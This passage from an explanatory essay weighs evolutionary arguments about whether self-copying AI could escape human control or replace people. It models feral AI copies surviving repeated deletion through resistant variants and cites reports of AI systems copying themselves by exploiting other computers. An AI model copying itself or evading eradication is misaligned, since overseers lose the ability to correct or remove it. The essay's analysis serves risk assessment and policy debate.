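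ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always took the likelier action would grow fastest for a while and then die out the first time that action was wrong. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of closing this gap. Under ordinary natural selection, individuals keep the f they inherit, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best type starts out rare. Adaptation is faster if individuals can learn well enough and pass on what they have learned. It is faster still if they can also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. But if an agent judges its variants by the wrong standard, it moves towards the wrong behaviour, and generating more variants gets it there sooner.

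Suppose p is really 0.7 but the evaluation uses 0.9. An agent that starts with f at 0.5 loses about 0.08 of growth per generation. As the agent improves by its own standard, f rises to 0.9, where the measured loss is zero but the true loss is about 0.15, nearly twice what it was at the start.

This result applies to AI bred by people as much as to AI evolving in the wild, since people can also set the wrong standard. It also weakens one fear about natural selection, because selection in the model acts on actual results and can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. The model includes no humans, so it does not predict that AI will replace them. A companion paper by Lo and Zhao examines when selection in interacting human and artificial populations produces AI behaviour that benefits people, and whether that behaviour lasts. This approach treats the outcome as dependent on conditions,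 whereas the title of Hendrycks's paper, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", states none.

### When control leaks

Of these claims, biology best supports the one that imperfect control selects for escape, since resistance to antibiotics and insecticides has evolved repeatedly. If AI systems copied themselves with inherited differences, attempts to delete them would favour the ones that were hardest to delete. Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate.

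Imperfect control can still succeed if the population disappears before a resistant variant establishes itself. Smallpox died out even though vaccination never reached everyone, because each case came to cause fewer than one new case on average.

Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet. Before each clean-up, every copy is replaced by 100 new ones, and the clean-up then deletes 99.9% of them. The population shrinks tenfold each time and is nearly gone after six rounds, having made about 111 million copies. Now suppose a few copies carry a change that gives them a 10% chance of surviving each clean-up. With the same clean-up, the chance that a resistant line takes hold is only about 1% if one copy in a billion has such a change, but about 67% if one in ten million does.

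Müller and colleagues recommend "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. The example suggests that eradication doesn't always require this much control, but it also shows why they want it. AI systems might produce useful changes much more often than bacteria do, because they could pass on what they learn and redesign themselves instead of relying on random mutations. Unlike a microbe, a system that can write software might also look for a way around attempts to eradicate it, so the record of drug resistance may understate the problem.

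Boudry expects an arms race with no permanent winner. Computer viruses have been evading antivirus software for decades without causing a global catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But people write most computer viruses, so they aren't a good guide to programs that evolve by themselves. Parasites that can infect several host species are also more dangerous to any one of them. A chytrid fungus that infects many amphibian species has helped wipe out dozens of them.

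Boudry acknowledges another exception, that humans helped drive several large mammals to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would be in a different position because they would also face domesticated AIs working for people. This defence works only if people can keep control of very capable AIs, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

### How close the danger is

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to *PNAS*, and Müller and colleagues replied in the journal in July 2026. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but Boudry thinks the original paper overstated how near it is.

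In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should plan for the worst that experts consider possible. They also cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they say this copying is not yet a result of evolution.

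Boudry responded that the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by giving up a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. That is a fair criticism of the principle as a general rule, but it matters less for the measure Müller and colleagues most want, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Boudry also supports that ban, and nobody in the exchange names a benefit that would be lost because of it.

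The breeder and ecosystem scenarios are hard to apply unless regulators can tell them apart. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its instructions, memories or code persist from one version to the next, whether it can alter them, whether something such as rewards, market success or survival determines which versions continue, and whether it can act on the outside world, for instance by using a web browser or renting computers. They also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry. Checking for the five properties would make the argument about timing easier to settle, because both sides could count how many of them a particular system has.

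### Sharing a world

Even a self-copying AI that people could not eliminate would not necessarily replace them. In the Lotka–Volterra model, two species that use different resources can both persist. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, suggests that AI might do little harm to living things if both humans and AI behave intelligently, because the two do best in very different environments. Müller and colleagues think the two will compete, because they share resources. Computers don't need food or drinking water, but they need electricity, land and materials.

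Different needs protect a population less when its competitor is very numerous. Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people if there were no AI, and that it supports a trillion AI systems however many people there are. If each AI system takes up a thousandth of the resources that a person needs, the human population in the model settles at 9 billion. If each takes up a hundredth, no people are left. The overlap is small in both cases, but the outcome depends on the AI systems' total demand. These figures are invented, and the model assumes that people never restrict the number of AIs.

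At present AI depends on people for chips, power and repairs, so the relationship is closer to mutual dependence than to competition. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* (2022) describes how Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. It responds that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves fully without human help and keep getting better at it. Copying software onto an existing computer is only part of that, because something must also build the computer. Hendrycks expects AIs eventually to become independent of people, but that would result from engineering and human decisions, and biology gives no estimate of how long it would take.

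Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that humans and AI could also merge and one day function as a single evolutionary individual, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. They compare this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. One of those microbes became the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy.

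Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that a merger in this sense happens when separate entities become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. A beaver dam affects the evolution of beavers, but each dam must be built anew, so beavers and dams do not form a lineage. Heavy use of AI would likewise not be enough, because a human–AI combination would have to reproduce, vary and pass on its differences as one unit. Today children do not inherit their parents' AI systems in this way, and Rainey and Hochberg's idea remains speculative.

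If humans and AI merged, AI would not simply replace humans, but humans might not keep much independence. Mitochondria survive in nearly every complex cell, yet they have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. We can't tell from this comparison whether humans would be more like the mitochondria or the host cell.

### No earlier case

Since AI has no precedent, a forecaster has to choose which past events to compare it with. Domestication is the most reassuring comparison, because people have domesticated a few dozen kinds of animal and none has replaced its breeders. But even if AI were a typical member of this group, no replacements in 40 cases would be compatible with a chance of up to about 7%. AI is hardly typical, since no domesticated animal had a realistic prospect of becoming more intelligent than its breeders.

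Szathmáry raises the possibility of a new major transition in evolution, like the origin of complex cells or of many-celled organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. Most left older forms of life in place. Bacteria, for example, are still abundant after well over a billion years alongside complex cells. A major transition would therefore not by itself mean that humans disappear.

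The arrival of humans is a more alarming comparison, because a species with new abilities spread across the world and many large animals died out. But humans already lived in the wild and reproduced independently, and AI systems do not. Observer selection also limits what we can infer from our own survival, since we would not be here to observe it if something had replaced us.
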